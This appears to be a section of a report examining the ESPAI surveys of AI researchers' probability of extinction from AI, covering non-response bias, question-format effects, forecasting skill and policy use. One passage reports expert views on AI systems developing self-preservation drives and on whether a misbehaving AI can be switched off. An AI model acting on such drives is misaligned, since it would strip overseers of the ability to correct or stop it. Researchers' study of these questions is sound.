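The closest ESPAI question is from 2023, when the team asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, faster progress by 39%, and the current speed by 27%. A majority for slowing or stopping in 2026 may reflect a real change of mind, but the 2023 question had no option to stop and was about optimism, not what anyone should do. Neither result shows how likely respondents think an extremely bad outcome is. A researcher who puts that probability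 at 1% may want to slow down because of misinformation or lost jobs, and one who puts it at 20% may want to go faster because they think an extremely good outcome is even more likely.

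## The dispute over what the 5% means, 2023 to 2026

The repeat surveys make it unlikely that the 5% was a fluke of 2016. But AI Impacts used much the same method each time, so a flaw in the method could have produced the same error in every survey. Critics have argued that worried researchers were more likely to respond, that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller, and that being skilled in machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Some add that nobody should base policy on such a number, whoever produced it.

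### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Grace (2024) summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on an online forum, where a commenter called lilly objected to the 15% response rate. lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Some leading medical journals require response rates above 60% to publish a survey. However, lilly's evidence that researchers are unconcerned was weak, since it came from conversations with two computer science professors.

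In reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the effect of the bias. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. If concerned researchers had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. He thought a threefold difference implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between groups such as academia and industry, and he expected any difference due to opinion to be about as large.

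Christiano's reasoning also works for other thresholds. If a share *s* of respondents is concerned, and concerned people were *k* times as likely to respond, then:

True share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

On the 2023 outcome question, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. The formula then gives:

| How many times as likely concerned researchers were to respond | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
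|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |

The median drops below 5% once the ratio passes about 1.4, which is within the range Christiano found plausible. A moderate bias could have raised a true median of 2% or 3% to 5%. His reply is therefore a good defense of the claim that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk, but a weaker defense of the 5% figure.

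In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think the bias was smaller than that. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, and the word "extinction" didn't appear until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions were the least concerned. In 2022 she also tried sending invitations under different affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

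Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people had at most discussed the subject a few times, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about it. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was also 5%.

This makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a milder kind of selection. Someone who has barely thought about the subject may still have a vague sense that AI will be a big deal, and so be more willing than an uninterested colleague to take a 15-minute survey about its future. The people in Grace's subgroup also chose to respond, so comparing them with other respondents can't show how the majority who didn't respond would have answered.

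Some people also decline to take part because of their opinions. In its 2024 survey, published in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common this motive is.

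The FAQ's checks are also mostly about 2023, and some don't apply to 2016. In 2016 only about three quarters of those who started the survey answered the outcome question. If all of the 117 or so who left early would have answered less than 5%, as few as 178 of the 472 starters (38%) would have given 5% or more. This assumption is extreme, since most of them probably left for other reasons, but the 2023 completion rate doesn't rule it out. But fame can't have distorted the 2016 results much, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and there was no earlier ESPAI for people to recognize.

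Samples dominated by concerned people give much higher estimates. A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders had a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 ESPAI, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Concerned people clearly did not dominate the ESPAI sample, though this comparison would not reveal a moderate excess of them.

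Expert surveys may also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This hardly matters for learning what AI researchers think, because the optimists are the population in question, but it matters more for estimating the actual risk.

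A better test would be to pay a small random sample enough that most respond, and compare their answers with everybody else's. Lilly suggested $100 each. Grace answered that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. The FAQ still lists much higher payments for some respondents as a way to measure the bias.

### Do people write 5% when they mean "tiny"?

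Grace had worried in 2017 that the 5% might come from "misuse of small probabilities". Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute later found some support for that worry in an experiment they ran alongside the forecasting tournament described in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

The participants were 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers first showed people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

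| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second format made people think in odds, after showing them a list that included some extremely unlikely events. Either change could have lowered their answers. Readers of the announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group the odds format with only common events as examples. Grace knew of no other observation of the effect when she wrote the FAQ.

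The lower answers are also hard to accept as people's true beliefs. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity is less likely to end within the century than a particular baby is to become president. Some participants may have meant that, but others may have just picked a number near the bottom of the list. The experiment is strong evidence that many people have no stable probability for extinction, but much weaker evidence about which format gets closer to their beliefs.

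An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's experts to be less affected by the question format, because most of them already had considered views on the subject. A critic answered that the experts' risk estimates would still collapse if the format shifted their answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of nearly a million. The employee's reason also applies poorly to the AI researchers who responded to ESPAI, many of whom had thought little about the subject.

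Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the other responses don't fit the theory. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they too meant something minuscule, or if they meant what they wrote while everyone who answered 5% was confused. If careful thought showed people that their number was far too high, those who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but in 2023 they gave similar or slightly higher ones.

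This is a good reply to the idea that people round tiny numbers up to 5%. Respondents were also willing to enter zero, as a quarter of them did for the worst outcome in 2022. But Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's forum post, suspected that many people put 5% for "small chance, don't know", and he took the survey's median as an upper bound on what researchers really believe. His objection is harder to answer, because people who do this have no more exact number in mind to round.

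If everyone in the 2023 survey who gave the worst outcome at least 5% but less than 10% meant "negligible", the median would be negligible too, because about a fifth of respondents would join the 42% who answered below 5%. The 38% who answered 10% or more would be unaffected. As with non-response, this objection could weaken the median much more easily than the finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk.

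Framing also explains why the 2016 respondents gave inconsistent dates for HLMI and full automation of labor. The median respondent gave 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 90 years until a 50% chance of full automation. The gap remained in the 2023 survey, where Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of full automation in 2116.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites both this gap and the odds experiment as evidence of how much wording can matter. One of the researchers behind that panel replied that the odds experiment concerned measuring very low probabilities, a different problem from question phrasing, and that people can reasonably dispute whether "all tasks" and "all occupations" mean the same thing. A difference in meaning may explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain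 all 50 years.

The team asked about dates in several ways because it knew that the format mattered. It worded the outcome question only one way in 2016, so nobody can tell from that survey how much the 5% depended on the wording. The extinction questions added later didn't require people to divide 100% among five options, and their medians were still 5% and 10%, so the five-way split probably didn't produce the 5%. But those questions also asked for percentages, so they don't show how researchers would answer in odds, which nobody seems to have tested.

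### Does skill in machine learning help?

Building AI systems and predicting their effects on humanity are different skills, and many people who are good at the first have spent little time on the second. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts knew the ideas behind concerns about AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of such a catastrophe.) The survey got 111 responses, about 10% of those contacted, mostly from academics.

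One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This is part of Russell's argument, which the 2016 respondents read and mostly thought important. Of Field's experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a mistake.)

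People can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of the same experts agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Still, the results fit Christiano's description of the typical ESPAI respondent as someone who hasn't thought seriously about AI's long-term impact but intuitively finds a range of bad outcomes plausible. Christiano considered this a much bigger complication than non-response.

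Unfamiliarity with safety research doesn't obviously push the 5% up, though. In Field's survey, the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research.

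The evidence for that is weak. Only about 26 people were in the more familiar group, so 15% of them is about four people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field also took part in, and they were both familiar with the concepts and worried. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. When Field had participants read a short passage, in most cases one warning about advanced technology, their opinions hardly changed. One would expect a larger change if they had merely been missing the arguments.

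In early 2023 Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 respondents' predictions about narrow tasks, such as playing particular games or transcribing speech. By his count, they had expected nine of the milestones to have happened by then, and ten had. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the respondents did only a little better than always saying 50%. But shifting all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse, so they were not consistently too early or too late.

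Since then their forecasts in mathematics have turned out far too slow.

| Milestone | Even odds, according to the 2016 respondents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | about 34 years (2050) | In November 2025 DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 problems; the best human score was 90 |
| Routinely and autonomously produce mathematics fit for top journals, including choosing the theorems | about 43 years (2059) | By late 2026 AI had proved major open problems, though people had usually posed them |
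| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | about 6 years (2022) | Missed; a record-setting robot that year folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |

A missed date doesn't by itself prove a forecast wrong, because an event given even odds of happening by a certain date should fail to happen by then half the time. A Putnam forecast that was 25 years too late is harder to excuse, especially since contest mathematics has clear scores and a record of past progress. The respondents' date for robots handling cloth was too early and their date for machines handling proofs was too late, so no simple correction, such as moving every date forward by a decade, would fix both.

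None of this gives a corrected value for the 5%. The outcome question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, so a respondent could badly misjudge when it will arrive and still be right about its effects. Respondents don't seem to have linked the two closely, because the median for the worst outcome stayed the same in 2023 even though their forecast for HLMI moved much earlier.

The errors do make it harder to give the 5% special authority. Researchers misjudged progress in their own field by decades, and the long-run effect of HLMI also depends on politics and economics. Grace concedes much of this in the FAQ, where she writes that answers to many of the questions vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, though their combined judgment could still be good. Nobody can yet check whether it is good on the outcome question.

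### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject the use of any such estimate, even from people with good forecasting records. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is reliable on this one, because events this rare give no chance to check whether the forecaster habitually overestimates their probability.

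Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. They also wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk. A reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued that putting probabilities on rare and unprecedented events is useful in general and sometimes useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

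The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Many news outlets reported this, including Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected other estimates, ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, put the chance at 10–20% while saying that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

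A week later the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". (She misreported the Anthropic estimate as a prediction for 2030.) She argued that a famous expert's number rests on the expert's reputation instead of data, and that averaging many experts only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She quoted Grace and colleagues' own admission in the 2023 ESPAI paper that the respondents show signs of being inaccurate forecasters. She also thought that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud.

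Shendruk's criticism is fair when aimed at people who treat the 5% as a measured risk, but less fair when aimed at the survey itself. One person's hunch may depend on who that person is, but the distribution of thousands of hunches is data about what researchers think, whether or not they are right. The worry about distraction doesn't fit the 2023 questionnaire very well either, because half of the respondents had to consider risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

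Grace replies to this kind of criticism that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that decides to rush a technology or to regulate it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes down a probability. When there is no trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

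That is a good reason to ask researchers what they think, but a poor one for putting their answer into a cost-benefit calculation. The graduates in the odds experiment show the difficulty. With a world population of 8 billion, their two median answers for extinction caused by AI imply:

0.02 × 8 billion = 160 million expected deaths

(1 / 30 million) × 8 billion ≈ 267 expected deaths

The first figure would justify almost any precaution, but the second would justify very little. Researchers' answers may change much less with the question format than the public's do, but until someone tests this, the survey gives little support to a policy that makes sense at 5% but not at 0.05%. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather people respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers.
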